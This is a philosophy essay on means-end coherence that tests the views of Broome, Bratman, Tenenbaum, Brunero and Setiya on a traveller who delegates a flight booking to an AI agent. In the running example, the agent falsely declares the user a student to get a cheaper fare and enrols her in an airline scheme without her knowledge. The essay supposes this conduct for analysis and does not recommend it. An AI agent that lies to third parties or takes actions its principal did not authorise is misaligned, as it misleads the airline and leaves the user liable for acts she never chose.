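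At five past eleven she is in her meeting, confident that the agent will find her a seat. She still intends to be in Lisbon and still believes that she can't get there without one. But she no longer believes that the seat is up to her, because the agent has its instruction and her card and will book a flight whether or not she now intends to have one. Under the requirement, she therefore no longer has to intend to have a seat, just as the traveller to Venice does not have to intend to wake.

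Other steps may still be up to her. If the agent runs on her laptop, which she usually shuts down when a meeting begins, she may believe that the agent will finish only if she now intends to leave the laptop on, and then she must intend to do so. If the agent runs on a company's servers, she doesn't need that intention. On Thursday she will have to get herself to the airport with her passport, which the agent cannot do for her. But on Wednesday, like the student with her paperwork, she can put off forming the intention to do this, as long as she trusts herself to form it in time.

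The requirement can also apply to flight C after the booking. If the agent has booked C and every other flight is full, then by Thursday morning the user must board C to reach Lisbon, and whether she boards is up to her. She must intend to board it or give up one of her other attitudes. This does not mean she must intend the false declaration, which the agent made the day before. But if the airline asks for proof at the gate and she can board only by repeating the claim that she is a student, this second lie is up to her in a way that the first was not.

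### Less than full trust

Because the requirement depends on the user's beliefs, a change in the agent's settings or in her confidence can make it apply to the seat again. The table shows what it requires of her in several variants of the case, assuming she doesn't give up her end or the beliefs described.

| Situation | What she believes | What the requirement asks her to intend |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can search and pay, and she trusts it fully | She will have a seat whether or not she now intends to | Only steps that are still up to her, such as leaving the laptop on |
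| The agent will not pay without her approval | She will have a seat only if she approves a purchase | To approve a purchase, once the decision can no longer wait |
| She thinks the agent will fail | She will have a seat only if she now intends to book one herself | To book one herself |
| She has no view about whether the agent will succeed | She might get a seat without now intending to | Nothing about the seat itself, but still any step she believes is up to her |
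| The agent hands the task back unfinished, and she reads its message | She will have a seat only if she now intends to finish the booking | To finish the booking |
| The airline sells seats only to members of its free loyalty scheme, which she has never heard of | Nothing about membership | Nothing about membership |

When a purchase needs her approval, getting the seat depends on her again, but she doesn't need to form the intention when she gives the instruction. She can trust herself to deal with the request when it arrives. If the airline will then hold the fare for only ten minutes, she can't put off the intention much longer. But an approval step doesn't always make the details of a purchase depend on her. If she knows that she clicks "approve" on every request without reading it, she must still intend to click, since the click won't happen otherwise. But she may believe that she would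 click whatever the screen said about fares and declarations. Her habit would then work much like the donkey, and those details would go through whether or not she intended them.

If she thinks the agent will fail, she is back where she was at eleven o'clock. The case is harder if she has no idea whether it will succeed. She then doesn't believe that she will have a seat only if she intends to, so Broome's formula doesn't require her to intend it. This seems too lenient. Suppose the donkey brays on only half of all mornings, and the traveller to Venice neither sets an alarm nor has any other plan for waking up. He doesn't violate the formula, because he thinks he may wake anyway, but he is plainly planning badly by taking a large risk that he could easily avoid. The formula doesn't cover this mistake because it concerns only what people simply believe.

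Broome thinks there are instrumental requirements besides the one in his formula, such as a requirement to intend whatever you believe is the best means to an end you intend. The traveller violates this requirement if he believes that setting an alarm is better than relying on half a donkey. For similar reasons, a user who believes she ought to look at her phone during the lunch break, in case the agent has failed, may have to intend to look at it.

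Despite her doubts, she must still intend the steps she believes are up to her. Brunero imagines a man who intends to lift a heavy log off his front porch but has no view about whether he will succeed. He believes that he will lift it only if he bends his knees. If he does not intend to bend them, Brunero says, we can criticize him as incoherent even though he never believed that he would succeed. Likewise, a user may be unsure whether the agent can find a seat. She must still intend to give it her card if she believes that it can't buy a seat without the card and that it won't get the card unless she now intends to provide it.

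When the agent hands the task back, whether the user is still coherent depends on when she finds out. Suppose it stops at noon because the airline has sent a security code to her phone, which she has switched off for a meeting. Until she reads the message, she still believes she will get a seat, so she is coherent, even though she will miss her meeting in Lisbon unless she looks at her phone soon. Switching off the phone may have been careless, but that is a different fault from intending an end while failing to intend a means she believes is up to her.

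In the loyalty scheme case, the agent takes a necessary means even though the requirement does not apply to the user. The airline will not sell her a seat on any of the flights unless she is a member, so the agent enrols her in order to make the booking. But she has no beliefs about the scheme, so she is not incoherent in failing to intend to join it. The encyclopedia also mentions a stricter description, on which a person is incoherent only if she *refuses* to intend the means, and the user cannot refuse something that has never occurred to her.

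### Tethering the donkey

This argument may seem to overlook what delegating is. The user started the agent to get a seat, whereas the traveller to Venice did not put the donkey in his neighbour's field. A better comparison might be a traveller who borrows a donkey the evening before his flight and tethers it under his window so that it will wake him. He surely intends to wake at six. By the same reasoning, delegating the booking would be a way of intending it.

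This is right about the traveller and often right about users. At eleven o'clock the user was required to intend to have a seat, and she carried out that intention by instructing the agent. We have no reason to think she lost it when the agent began its search. But the dependence condition concerns what she would be incoherent not to intend, not what she in fact intends. If the man with the borrowed donkey stopped intending to wake at six once he had tied the rope, his attitudes would not conflict and he would still catch his plane.

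People can also delegate an end without intending any particular means to it. Another user might ask the agent to get her to Lisbon by noon on Thursday without thinking about how. She intends to be there, and she intends the agent to arrange it, but showing that she intends to have a seat on a plane would take a further argument. (Whether she can intend the agent's own actions at all is a separate question.) Even the user who does intend to have a seat has not thereby settled on C, let alone on how the agent pays for it.

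### Which of her intentions the seat depends on

A critic might agree that the user need not intend the booking for its own sake but deny that it will happen whatever she intends. The agent is running only because she intended to start it, and it will not finish if she decides to stop it.

The first of these facts is about the past. Broome's formula concerns what she intends at a particular time, and her intentions at five past eleven cannot undo the instruction she gave at eleven. A means is also up to a person only if it depends on her intending that very means, not just on some other intention of hers. The Queen will be awake at six because she intends to feed the corgis, and the doctor's patient will die because the doctor intends to relieve her pain. Both things will happen without the Queen also intending to be awake or the doctor also intending to kill.

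A better objection is that the user can stop the agent. If she no longer intended to have a seat, it would most likely be because she had decided not to go to Lisbon, and then she would stop the agent and have no seat. So perhaps, after all, she would have no seat if she did not intend to have one, and the booking is up to her in exactly Broome's sense.

The formula does not specify what else should stay the same when we imagine the intention away. If we allowed the end to change, we would get the wrong answer about the donkey as well, because a man who had decided not to go to Venice might put in earplugs and sleep until nine. To see that he need not intend to wake at six, we have to imagine that he still intends to fly and lacks only the intention to wake. That seems fair, since the requirement applies only to people who have the end. If we likewise imagine that the user still intends to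 be in Lisbon, she has no reason to stop the agent, and it will book the seat.

This reply won't work for users who watch an agent's every step and stop anything they have not actively decided on. Such a user could keep intending her end and still believe that no purchase will go through unless she intends it. The seat is then still up to her, much as it would be if the agent had to ask for approval.

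### Filling the gap in her plan

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) writes that partial plans pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. If a user plans to be in Lisbon but doesn't have a flight yet, the plan is her own, so it may seem that she must fill the gap herself, whoever searches for one.

But Bratman demands that her subplans be as extensive as *she believes* success requires at the time. At five past eleven, she has instructed the agent, and she intends to read its confirmation after her meeting and go to the airport when it tells her to. If she believes that this is enough for now, her plan meets the demand. A plan can rely on a belief about what someone else will do where it would otherwise need another intention. Bratman's own plan for flying home, for example, relied on his spouse to meet him, and he needed no subplan for his spouse's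 journey.

Filtering out options that conflict with the user's other plans is harder to delegate. Suppose the user has promised to have dinner with her brother in Berlin on Wednesday evening but has not told the agent. If she were choosing a flight herself, she would rule out any that left before the dinner ended, just as Bratman ruled out the afternoon limousine because he was meeting a friend. The agent may book one that leaves at seven. Once she finds out, she cannot coherently keep both plans. She could have avoided the conflict by telling the agent about the dinner, and coherence would have given her grounds to do so if she believed it would otherwise choose a flight that clashed.

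Her plan also has to guide what she does next. She can't decide when to leave for the airport until she knows when her flight departs, so at some point she must learn which flight the agent has booked and plan the rest of her trip around it. Bratman's demand therefore still applies to her to some extent after she has delegated, but only to details that her own later steps depend on. She needs to know the departure time and the terminal, but she can board the plane without knowing that the agent declared her a student, unless somebody at the airport asks.

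### Intending what she need not intend

A person may intend something even when the requirement does not oblige her to. Imagine a second doctor in the full hospital. He knows the morphine will kill the patient, and he would give it in any case to relieve her pain. But he has also settled on her death as his way of freeing the bed. The requirement does not oblige either doctor to intend the death, because both believe it will happen whether or not they intend it, but the second doctor does intend it.

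Kamm uses a test for telling such people apart, which she takes from Bratman. As Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, reports her reading of it, people who intend to bring something about do three things:

- They look for means of bringing it about.
- They try another way if the first fails.
- So far as they are rational, they rule out intentions that conflict with it.

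Kamm applies the test to a runaway trolley heading towards five people. Someone can turn it onto another track, but that track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will still kill them unless it hits a bystander whose body stops it. Kamm argues that the person who turns the trolley need not intend the hit, even though the five will die without it, because that person does not meet the test's conditions.

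The test can distinguish two users who give their agents the same instruction. One has noticed on earlier trips that this agent falsely claims student fares, and she chooses it for that reason. If an airline rejected the false declaration, she would tell the agent to try another airline. She also drops a plan to book through her employer's travel office, because the office would check the fare. She intends the lie, even though the agent, once running, will tell it whether or not she still intends it. The other user has never thought about fares and shows none of these signs. The requirement does not distinguish them, because neither needs the declaration to reach Lisbon.

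The test is less decisive about the seat itself. If the agent failed, most users would book a flight themselves, but this wouldn't settle whether they had intended to have a seat all along. A user who had left the whole matter to the agent would also book one, because on learning of the failure she would believe that the seat was up to her again and would have to form the intention then.

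## When several means would do and the agent picks one

An AI agent that books a trip makes many small choices, most of which it could have made differently. It searches one website before another, picks a morning departure over an evening one, and pays with one of the cards on file. The requirement to intend necessary means covers only what the user believes her end depends on, so it does not cover choices like these, where any of several options would achieve her end.

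### What the three flights have in common

Suppose the user has looked at the fares before handing over the task. She knows that A, B and C all have seats and that nothing else will get her to Lisbon by noon on Thursday. The argument from alternatives then runs as follows:

1. She believes that she will be there in time only if she has a seat on A, B or C.
2. She does not believe that she will be there in time only if she has a seat on C, because A or B would do.
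3. The requirement applies to a means only if she believes that her end depends on it.
4. So the requirement may tell her to intend to have a seat on one of the three, but it does not tell her to intend to have a seat on C.

(Step 4 says "may" because of the dependence condition. Once the agent is at work, she may not have to intend even the seat.)

The user intended the agent to book one of the three flights, and it booked C, but it doesn't follow that she intended C. Intending to have one of them does not entail intending to have any particular one, just as a detective can be sure that one of three suspects is guilty without being sure that any particular suspect is. If it entailed intending all three, she would intend to spend 450 euros out of a budget of 400 and to be on three planes. Nor can it entail intending exactly one, because something in her mind would have to single that one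 out, and before the search nothing does.

Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, shows what goes wrong if we replace "necessary" with "sufficient" in the requirement. Suppose a man intends to give money to a charity and knows that he could post a cheque or put cash in the donation box. He decides to post a cheque. The altered requirement would wrongly count him as irrational for not also intending to use the box.

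The false declaration is one step further from the user's end, since only C requires it. Someone booking C herself, and knowing this, would have to intend the declaration or give up the booking, but a user who intends only to be in Lisbon doesn't have to do either.

The necessary means, then, are those that all the sufficient means have in common. Each of the three flights requires a seat, a passport or identity card, and at least 120 euros. If every airline sold its last seats only to people who claimed to be students, the lie would be necessary too.

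The user can also narrow the options. If she wants to be in Lisbon for under 130 euros, only C will do. If she knows the fares and is booking for herself, she must intend to book C, raise her limit or stay at home. If she gives an agent the same limit without checking the fares, she can coherently not intend to book C, even though she has left the agent no other way to do what she asked.

Without an agent, she would eventually have to choose a particular flight in order to book one. Even then, rationality would require her only to intend one of the flights, not any particular one. With an agent, she might not intend any particular flight until she reads the confirmation.

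### Whether rationality requires the best means

Broome adds a requirement to intend whatever you believe is the best means to an end you intend, and this does apply to choices among alternatives. If the user believes that C is the best way to reach Lisbon, it would be irrational for her to keep that belief and still intend to reach Lisbon without intending to take C.

But Broome's extra requirement is too strict if "best" means most efficient. Way's entry for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of someone travelling from London to Paris. Flying may be the best way to get there, but it may be rational to take a slower route that would let him visit friends. Similarly, a user could agree that C is the cheapest way to Lisbon and rationally prefer A because it is direct.

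If "best" means best all things considered, the requirement is more plausible. But then a user who thinks it shabby to lie to save 30 euros does not believe that C is the best means, so the requirement does not oblige her to intend it. On this reading, the requirement is also less about means and ends than about intending what one thinks is best. Someone who violates it resembles the niece who believes she ought to visit her uncle but doesn't intend to.

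Either way, it applies only to a user who has a belief about which flight is best, and people often delegate a choice so that they won't have to form such a belief. The agent may rank flight C first, but the user doesn't form a belief about C from a ranking she hasn't seen. She may well believe that leaving the choice to the agent is the best means, and if so, she must intend to do that.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith and Ralph Wedgwood also find the usual focus on necessary means too narrow. Wedgwood (2011) agrees with Raz that myths about instrumental rationality have misled many philosophers, but he argues that instrumental rationality is a real and distinctive part of rationality. Smith's *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality* (2004) is about desires rather than intentions. He thinks instrumental rationality consists in coherence between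 what a person wants for its own sake and what she believes would bring it about.

Desire extends to non-necessary means more plausibly than intention does. If the user wants to be in Lisbon and believes that each flight would get her there, she can coherently have some desire for each, just as Bratman could want both to play basketball and to finish his paper. The man with the cheque could likewise see something attractive in using the donation box. But a desire for C does little to make C the user's own means, because she would have the same sort of desire for A and B and would not be settled on any of them. If the agent picked C, it would have picked something that appealed to her in one respect, which is much less than something she intended.

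### Pursuing some sufficient means

In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum says that a person pursuing an end is irrational if she knowingly fails to pursue some means sufficient for it. She doesn't have to take the best means, only one that will work. The man who posts a cheque meets this requirement and can ignore the donation box.

Tenenbaum's theory is about actions, whereas on the usual view an intention to reach an end creates a demand for a further intention. In an example from *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum, 2023), someone is making a cake and is therefore making the batter. Ends like this one are indeterminate, because the baker has not decided exactly how good the cake must be or how late it can be ready. A rational baker takes means that suffice for an acceptable cake, and there need not be a best one. The user's end is also indeterminate,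 because she has not said whether she minds a stop on the way. A and B can therefore both be acceptable ways of achieving it, and she is equally rational whichever one the agent books.

There is an exception when one option is better than another by the user's own standards and doesn't interfere with her other ends. In *Rational Powers in Interaction* (2023), Tenenbaum imagines that he is about to buy a pretty good car when he finds that he can have an excellent one for the same price. He says he must then buy the excellent one, as long as this doesn't affect his other ends. Suppose C were exactly like B apart from the lower fare and the false declaration. A user who wanted to save money, and had no end that the lie would damage, would have to choose C over B if she were choosing for herself. She wouldn't have to if she also aimed to deal honestly with people, because choosing C would undermine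 that aim. Tenenbaum compares pursuing one end in a way that undermines another to getting apples by crashing your car into the tree.

The user can easily meet his demand by delegating. If she knows that the agent can book a seat, instructing it, going to the airport and boarding are together sufficient for reaching Lisbon, and she can pursue these means without pursuing any particular flight. She does not have to work on the trip all afternoon. Tenenbaum's baker is baking a cake the whole time, even though he checks on the cat between turning on the oven and whipping the eggs, and listens to the radio before measuring the flour. He would go wrong only if he did something in the gaps that spoiled the cake, such as listening to the radio until the eggs collapsed. The user's afternoon meeting can likewise be a gap in her journey to Lisbon.

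Brunero objects that a theory about actions applies too late. He imagines deciding to swim in a race tomorrow, knowing that he must register online. Registration is about to close, and he still doesn't intend to register. He already seems irrational, though he has done nothing toward swimming in the race. Tenenbaum can reply that forming the intention begins the action, which has a gap at the start. But if the swimmer never does anything further, Brunero says, there is no larger action for the gap to belong to. A user who has decided to be in Lisbon but hasn't yet instructed the agent is in the swimmer's position. Tenenbaum denies that his theory clearly leaves anything out here, but Brunero's proposal to let intentions for the future create demands, as actions do, seems simple and sensible.

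### Patty and the dean

Brunero's other objection has more to do with flight C. Patty, the new chair of a philosophy department, wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses to do it. Instead, she lobbies his advisory committee and writes a detailed request, unsure whether these will be enough. Blackmail is the only means she knows to be sufficient, and she isn't pursuing it, so she seems irrational under Tenenbaum's principle. Brunero thinks she isn't irrational. If she believed blackmail was also necessary, she would have to intend it or give up the hire, but she believes the committee might be persuaded.

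The Lisbon case can take the same form. Suppose A and B are full but have waiting lists, while C still has seats at the student fare. The user knows that C would get her there, but she refuses to lie to get a seat and joins both waiting lists. She does not seem irrational either.

Way says that rationality requires people to take any necessary means "and (so) some sufficient means", which might appear to support Tenenbaum. Way has a point, since nobody reaches an end without doing something that turns out to be enough. But Patty's lobbying may turn out to be enough, and so may the waiting lists. Neither woman takes a means that she *knows* to be enough, but requiring that would be a stronger demand.

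In his book, Tenenbaum replies that someone who won't take the only means she knows to be sufficient should change her end from getting the hire to *trying* to get it. Lobbying the committee is certainly sufficient for trying. He regards trying as a different action, and in his 2023 replies he illustrates this with a driver who learns that roadblocks may have cut off Rome. The driver can no longer say "I am driving to Rome", only that he is trying to. Trying also has standards of its own, because someone trying to do something will, insofar as she is trying, prefer means that are more likely to succeed. Without such a standard, a would-be homeowner could count as rationally pursuing a house by chatting to a rich stranger who might take a liking to her and buy her one.

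Brunero gives four reasons for doubting that this reply works:

- Patty would say that she is pursuing a hire, and it is odd to describe her as pursuing an attempt.
- Redescribing her end can hide conflicts. Suppose the chair automatically joins the hiring committee once the dean approves a hire. Patty cannot get a hire and stay off the committee, but she can *try* to get a hire and stay off it.
- If the lobbying succeeds, an observer could reasonably call it part of getting the hire, which was supposed not to be what she was doing.
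- The reply excuses too many people. Another chair, Phobic Patty, could get her hire by collecting a form from Mathematics Hall, but she has an intense and irrational fear of the building and lobbies the committee instead. She is just as unwilling to take the means she knows would work, so her end should become trying as well, and she should be rational too.

The last of these is the most serious. Tenenbaum could answer that a person who is trying to get a hire should prefer the likelier means, and that fetching the form is likelier to succeed than lobbying, but blackmail is also likelier to succeed than lobbying. To excuse the first Patty, he would have to point to another of her ends, such as behaving decently, and Phobic Patty also has another end, staying out of Mathematics Hall. Tenenbaum wants a theory of instrumental rationality to allow whatever ends people have, so it is hard to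 see how he could treat the two women differently. Brunero concludes that we need to ask whether their reasons for refusing are good. We need to ask the same about travellers, because refusing C because it involves a lie is different from refusing an honestly priced seat because the flight number contains a 13.

In *Rational powers and inaction*, Paul questions Tenenbaum's decision to start from cases in which the person knows of a means that will work. People who delegate often don't know of one. The user may know that the agent usually books flights successfully without knowing that it will succeed this time. On Tenenbaum's view, she is then, strictly, only trying to get to Lisbon, and the standard for trying would favour a reliable agent over an unreliable one, other things being equal.

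If the agent books C while A and B have only waiting lists, it has taken the only course that was sure to work. Even Tenenbaum's principle does not imply that the user had to take that course, since she could have settled for trying to get to Lisbon. If Brunero is right, she could have kept getting to Lisbon as her end and pursued it through the waiting lists.

### Means that actually work

All of these proposals depend on what the person believes or knows. *The Instrumental Rule* (2020) argues that the instrumental rule is to take means that actually suffice for your end, and that nearly everyone is wrong to think it is about intending means you believe to be necessary. It claims this version explains everything the usual one does, as well as what makes some exercises of the will correct.

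This changes what counts as success for a user who has delegated. Suppose the agent has booked C, and the airline discovers the false declaration overnight and cancels the ticket. The user has been coherent throughout, since she intended to be in Lisbon, had good evidence that the agent would find her a seat, and overlooked nothing she believed was up to her. But instructing this agent did not suffice to get her there, so she has fallen short of the rule. If the airline never checks, the same instruction does suffice and she has followed the rule, although nothing in her mind is different.

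Broome's objection to Raz's looser wording applies here too, since a person can fail to take the means that would have worked and still be entirely rational. The proposal is more attractive as an account of successful action than of rationality. A user whose ticket the airline has cancelled has failed to do what she set out to do, and a rule that counts this as a failure is useful. But the rule gives C no special status. If A and B would also have got her to Lisbon, she could have followed a rule to take means that suffice by choosing either of them.

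### After the agent has chosen

No version of the requirement singles out C merely because it would work, but booking C can change what the user is later required to intend. Suppose the agent buys the ticket at noon on Wednesday and the user reads the confirmation at five, when A and B still have seats. Even if she can't get her 120 euros back, she could buy a seat on B and have spent 270 in all, or on A and have spent 300, and both totals are within her budget. Boarding C is therefore not yet necessary for reaching Lisbon, and she can satisfy the requirement without intending to board it.

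By nine that evening, she knows that A and B have sold out. Boarding C is now necessary for the trip, and it is up to her. If she has to set an alarm tonight for a six o'clock departure, she can't put off forming the intention to board. She must intend to board C, give up the trip, or find grounds for revising her belief that only C will get her there.

A means becomes necessary when the alternatives disappear, whatever the cause. She need not have wanted C, and an agent need not have chosen it. She would be in the same position if she had held a ticket for C and a storm had grounded the other two planes. The agent's choice determines which steps she then has to take. If it had booked A, and A left at eight, she could have slept two more hours.

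On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to board C partly because of what the agent did. The agent therefore helps create a requirement for her by spending her money, which might look like a new kind of bootstrapping. But on either reading she is free of the requirement if she gives up the trip, and she, not the agent, decides whether she still intends to be in Lisbon.

The requirement does not cover the false declaration, because her intentions now cannot affect what the agent has already done. Her end may not even have depended on the declaration, since the agent would probably have booked B without it. She can be glad about the declaration, ashamed of it or willing to profit from it, but she cannot now be irrational for failing to intend it.

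She can still decide what to do about the ticket. Suppose the airline lets passengers correct their details at check-in and pay the difference between the student fare and the full one. She could reach Lisbon by correcting the record, or by saying nothing and flying as a student. Either would be enough, so the requirement doesn't determine which she takes, but this time she makes the choice instead of the agent. If she reads the confirmation, notices the student fare and decides to travel on it anyway, she intends to travel at a fare she knows she isn't entitled to, even though she never intended the declaration that obtained it.

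## Setiya's account: the requirement as a demand on beliefs

Some philosophers think the requirement to intend necessary means concerns how a person's beliefs fit with one another, rather than how her intentions fit with her beliefs. They hold that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Suppose the user in Berlin intends to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday and believes she will get there by then only if she intends to instruct the agent. She then also believes that she will be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday, and it follows from these two beliefs that she intends to instruct the agent. If she doesn't believe that she intends this, she has missed an obvious inference, like someone who knows that it is Sunday and that the bank never opens on Sundays but has no opinion about whether the bank is open.

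Kieran Setiya defends this view, cognitivism about instrumental reason, in a 2007 paper of that name. Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and R. Jay Wallace have defended other versions. If cognitivism is right, the requirement that people intend the means to their ends follows from ordinary rules for belief and needs no separate explanation.

### Why intending might involve believing

Philosophers who connect intention with belief disagree about how close the connection is. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that intending to do something is the same as believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues that anyone who intends to do something also believes they will do it, but that the belief is no part of the intention. Setiya's derivation arguably needs only the weaker claim that intending is always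 accompanied by the belief.

Much of the support for this claim comes from how people talk. If the user tells a colleague "I'm going to be in Lisbon on Thursday", the sentence can express both her intention and a belief about where she will be. *Why Cognitivism?* reports that Setiya considers this the most powerful argument for the claim, and traces it to an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's. Someone who says "I'm just going to get up" and then stays in bed can't dismiss the question "Why didn't you get up?" by replying that he wasn't talking about the future.

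But people use the same form of words to express other attitudes, as when a five-year-old declares that she is going to be prime minister. *Why Cognitivism?* also suggests that the belief may be something listeners infer from the conversation rather than part of intending. In a dialogue by Paul Grice, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and adds that he may be in prison by then. His listener protests that he should have mentioned this to begin with, which is a complaint that he was misleading. Brunero imagines a golfer who sounds candid rather than confused when she says, after sinking a difficult putt, "I intended to make that, but really didn't think I would."

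Another argument appeals to planning. Schwenkler asks why anyone who intends to go to a conference would book a hotel room in the host city unless he believed he was going to be there. Brunero answers a similar argument from Velleman by pointing out that people also plan around what is merely likely. If you intend to shoot in a basketball game, your teammate may move into position for the rebound, which he wouldn't do if he assumed you would score.

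### The two formulas

*Why Cognitivism?* sets out two formulas from Setiya's work, which have the same two conditions:

- You intend to achieve an end.
- You believe that you will not achieve it unless you take a certain means because you now intend to take it.

According to the belief formula, rationality requires that, if both conditions hold, you believe that you will take the means because you now intend to. According to the practical formula, rationality requires that, if both hold, you now intend to take the means. Both formulas have wide scope, so you can also satisfy them by giving up the end or the belief about the means.

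We can derive the belief formula by considering the user at eleven o'clock, before she has instructed the agent:

1. She intends to be in Lisbon by noon on Thursday.
2. Intending involves believing, so she believes that she will be there.
3. She believes that she will be there only if she instructs the agent because she now intends to.
4. Rationality requires that, if a person believes P and believes that if P then Q, she believes Q. (Philosophers call this requirement closure.)
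5. So, if she keeps the beliefs in steps 2 and 3, she violates closure unless she believes that she will instruct the agent because she now intends to.

She can also satisfy closure by giving up one of those beliefs. If she stops believing that she will be in Lisbon, she no longer intends to be there, because intending involves believing.

To reach the practical formula, Setiya has to get from her belief that she intends to instruct the agent to her actually intending to. The clause "because she now intends to" makes this possible, since the derivation then ends with a belief that is true only if she has the intention. Without the clause, it would end with the belief that she will instruct the agent, which she might hold just because she always does so at about this time of day.

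The clause also serves the same purpose as Broome's dependence condition, so under the formulas neither the traveller with the donkey nor the doctoral student with her paperwork violates the requirement.

Cognitivism can explain, without giving the ruler any reason to kill his rival, what is wrong with his not intending to. He believes that he will stay in power and that he will do so only if he intends the killing, but he hasn't drawn the conclusion. *Why Cognitivism?* observes that cognitivism might also show whether people have reason to be coherent in their plans, since the answer would be the same as for their beliefs. But whether people have reason to be coherent in their beliefs is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz argues that if a person's beliefs are inconsistent, at least one must be false, but it doesn't follow that she ought to give up any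 particular one.

### Being wrong about what you intend

The last step of Setiya's derivation faces a difficulty, because people can be wrong about their own intentions. Suppose the agent will not pay without the user's approval, and she knows that she will forget to look at her phone unless she decides now to look at it. She thinks she has decided, but she only considered it. Her beliefs fit together, since she believes that she will be in Lisbon, that this depends on her intending to look at her phone, and that she does intend to. But she does not intend to, so she violates the practical formula.

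Bratman describes a case in which a person is wrong about which end they intend. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, you intend to go shopping on Thursday, but you have forgotten that you changed your mind and believe that you intend to go on Friday. You may then not believe that you will go on Thursday. If so, intending to do something doesn't always involve believing that you will do it.

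A cognitivist could claim that believing you intend something is enough for you to intend it. Bratman doubts this, and it does seem unlikely, since people are often wrong about their other attitudes. Setiya argues that a false belief about one's own intention is possible but irrational in this context. He needs a special reason for this, because a false belief is not usually incoherent. Broome suggested in 2009 that people who *believe* they intend something believe that they will do it. This fits the shopper, who expects to go on Friday, but doesn't cover intentions that people don't know they have. By 2013, Broome was arguing against cognitivist explanations of coherence.

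Brunero thinks a cognitivist may do best to accept that people in this position are not irrational. Someone isn't incoherent for failing to intend a step she doesn't know is necessary, or one she wrongly trusts herself to intend later. Perhaps a mistake about her present intentions excuses her in the same way. This is more plausible than it first sounds, but the practical formula would need an exception for people who are wrong about what they intend.

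### Intending without expecting to succeed

Bratman's best-known counterexample is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home. He knows he tends to go on "autopilot" once he is cycling, so he has no view about whether he will stop. The requirement still seems to apply to him. If he believes he will get to the bookstore only if he intends to turn left on Bookstore Lane, and he doesn't intend to turn, he is incoherent. But he doesn't believe he will stop, so Setiya's derivation fails at its second step.

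Harman replies that the cyclist intends only to *try* to stop there. Brunero argues that this does not help. The cyclist may remember that he tried last week and failed because, when the moment came, he didn't intend to turn left. So he knows that he can try without intending to turn. If he intends only to try, turning is not necessary for his end, and cognitivism can't explain why he is incoherent.

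Velleman, developing another of Harman's suggestions, says that "intend" is ambiguous. It can mean that a person has a plan and regards the outcome as settled, or that he has a goal without regarding the outcome as settled. Only plans would then involve belief. Brunero replies that people can be incoherent about their goals in the same way. If lifting the heavy log were only the man's goal, he would be no less incoherent in not intending to bend his knees. A cognitivist could say that this is a different fault with a different explanation, but the two faults look so similar that the same explanation would probably work for both.

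### A weaker claim and two remaining doubts

Some cognitivists therefore start from a weaker claim about belief. On Wallace's version, people who intend something need only believe that it is possible. Brunero suggests that even this may be too strong, because you could intend to go shopping this evening without a view on whether the only mall in town is open.

Brunero bases what he considers the best version of cognitivism on the still weaker claim that nobody intends to do what she believes she certainly won't do. Suppose the user intends to go to Lisbon but doesn't intend to instruct the agent, knows that she doesn't, and believes that without this intention she certainly won't get there. Closure requires her to conclude that she certainly won't get there, unless she revises one of these beliefs. If she draws that conclusion, she no longer intends to go. So as long as she is incoherent,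 she also violates closure.

Anscombe's example of a man clinging to a ledge seems to count against even this claim. The man intends to hold on, although he is as certain as he can be that he will have to let go. But Brunero replies that the man may intend only to hold on for as long as he can, and he isn't certain that he will fail at that.

Brunero defends this version against its rivals, but he doubts that it explains the requirement. Even if everyone who is incoherent about means and ends also violates closure, that might not be what is wrong with them. One of his two reasons for doubt is that cognitivism explains little else. It is irrational to intend to go to Lisbon and also intend not to go, but it is consistent to believe that you may go and that you may not. The claim that intending involves believing you will succeed would explain this conflict, but the weaker claims do not. Cognitivists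 also haven't explained what is wrong with the niece who believes that she ought to visit her uncle but doesn't intend to. A cognitivist can answer that requirements of rationality need not all have the same source, and Brunero himself treats cognitivism's limited scope only as grounds for suspicion.

He considers his other doubt more serious. When a person finds that her beliefs violate closure, she should look at the evidence to decide which to change. The user has excellent evidence that she doesn't intend to instruct the agent, since she has only to ask herself. If rules for belief settle the matter, she should keep that belief and conclude that she won't be in Lisbon. Cognitivism therefore implies that the rational way to resolve incoherence is nearly always to give up the end. But it would be at least as rational for her to decide to instruct the agent.

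Marušić and Schwenkler's view suggests a reply. If intentions are beliefs that rest on practical reasoning, the user doesn't have to wait for evidence that she will instruct the agent. She can decide to do it because she has good reasons to go to Lisbon, and her earlier belief that she doesn't intend to will be out of date. This is a much better description of what people do. But then her reasons for acting, and not just her evidence, determine which beliefs she should change. So the requirement is a demand on beliefs only if we count as beliefs some attitudes that look very much like ordinary intentions.

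### Ten steps to a seat

Cognitivism offers a simple account of what changes when the user delegates. At five past eleven, she believes that she will be in Lisbon, that she will be there only if she has a seat, and that the agent will get her one. These beliefs fit together, so Setiya's formulas, like Broome's, no longer require her to intend to have a seat. A cognitivist can add that her plan needed only the belief that she would have one, all along. At eleven, that belief had to rest on her own intention to get a seat, but once she has delegated, it can rest on the agent's record.

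The two accounts differ if she plans on being in Lisbon but has no view about whether the agent will succeed. Broome's formula seemed too lenient here, as it did with the traveller whose donkey brays on only half of all mornings. If intending involves believing, both she and the traveller violate closure. The traveller believes that he will fly to Venice, and that he will do so only if he wakes at six, but he doesn't believe that he will wake then. The user likewise believes that she will be in Lisbon and that she needs a seat, but not that she will have one. She could satisfy closure by booking a seat herself, finding good evidence that the agent is reliable, or no longer planning on Lisbon.

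An agent can be reliable at every step and still leave room for a good deal of doubt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the booking takes ten steps and that the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a failure at any step loses the seat, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. To bring the whole booking up to 95 per cent, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.5 per cent of the time. (The assumption of independence matters. If failures tend to come together, for example because the airline's website is having a bad day, the chance that all ten steps succeed is higher than 60 per cent, though it can't exceed 95.)

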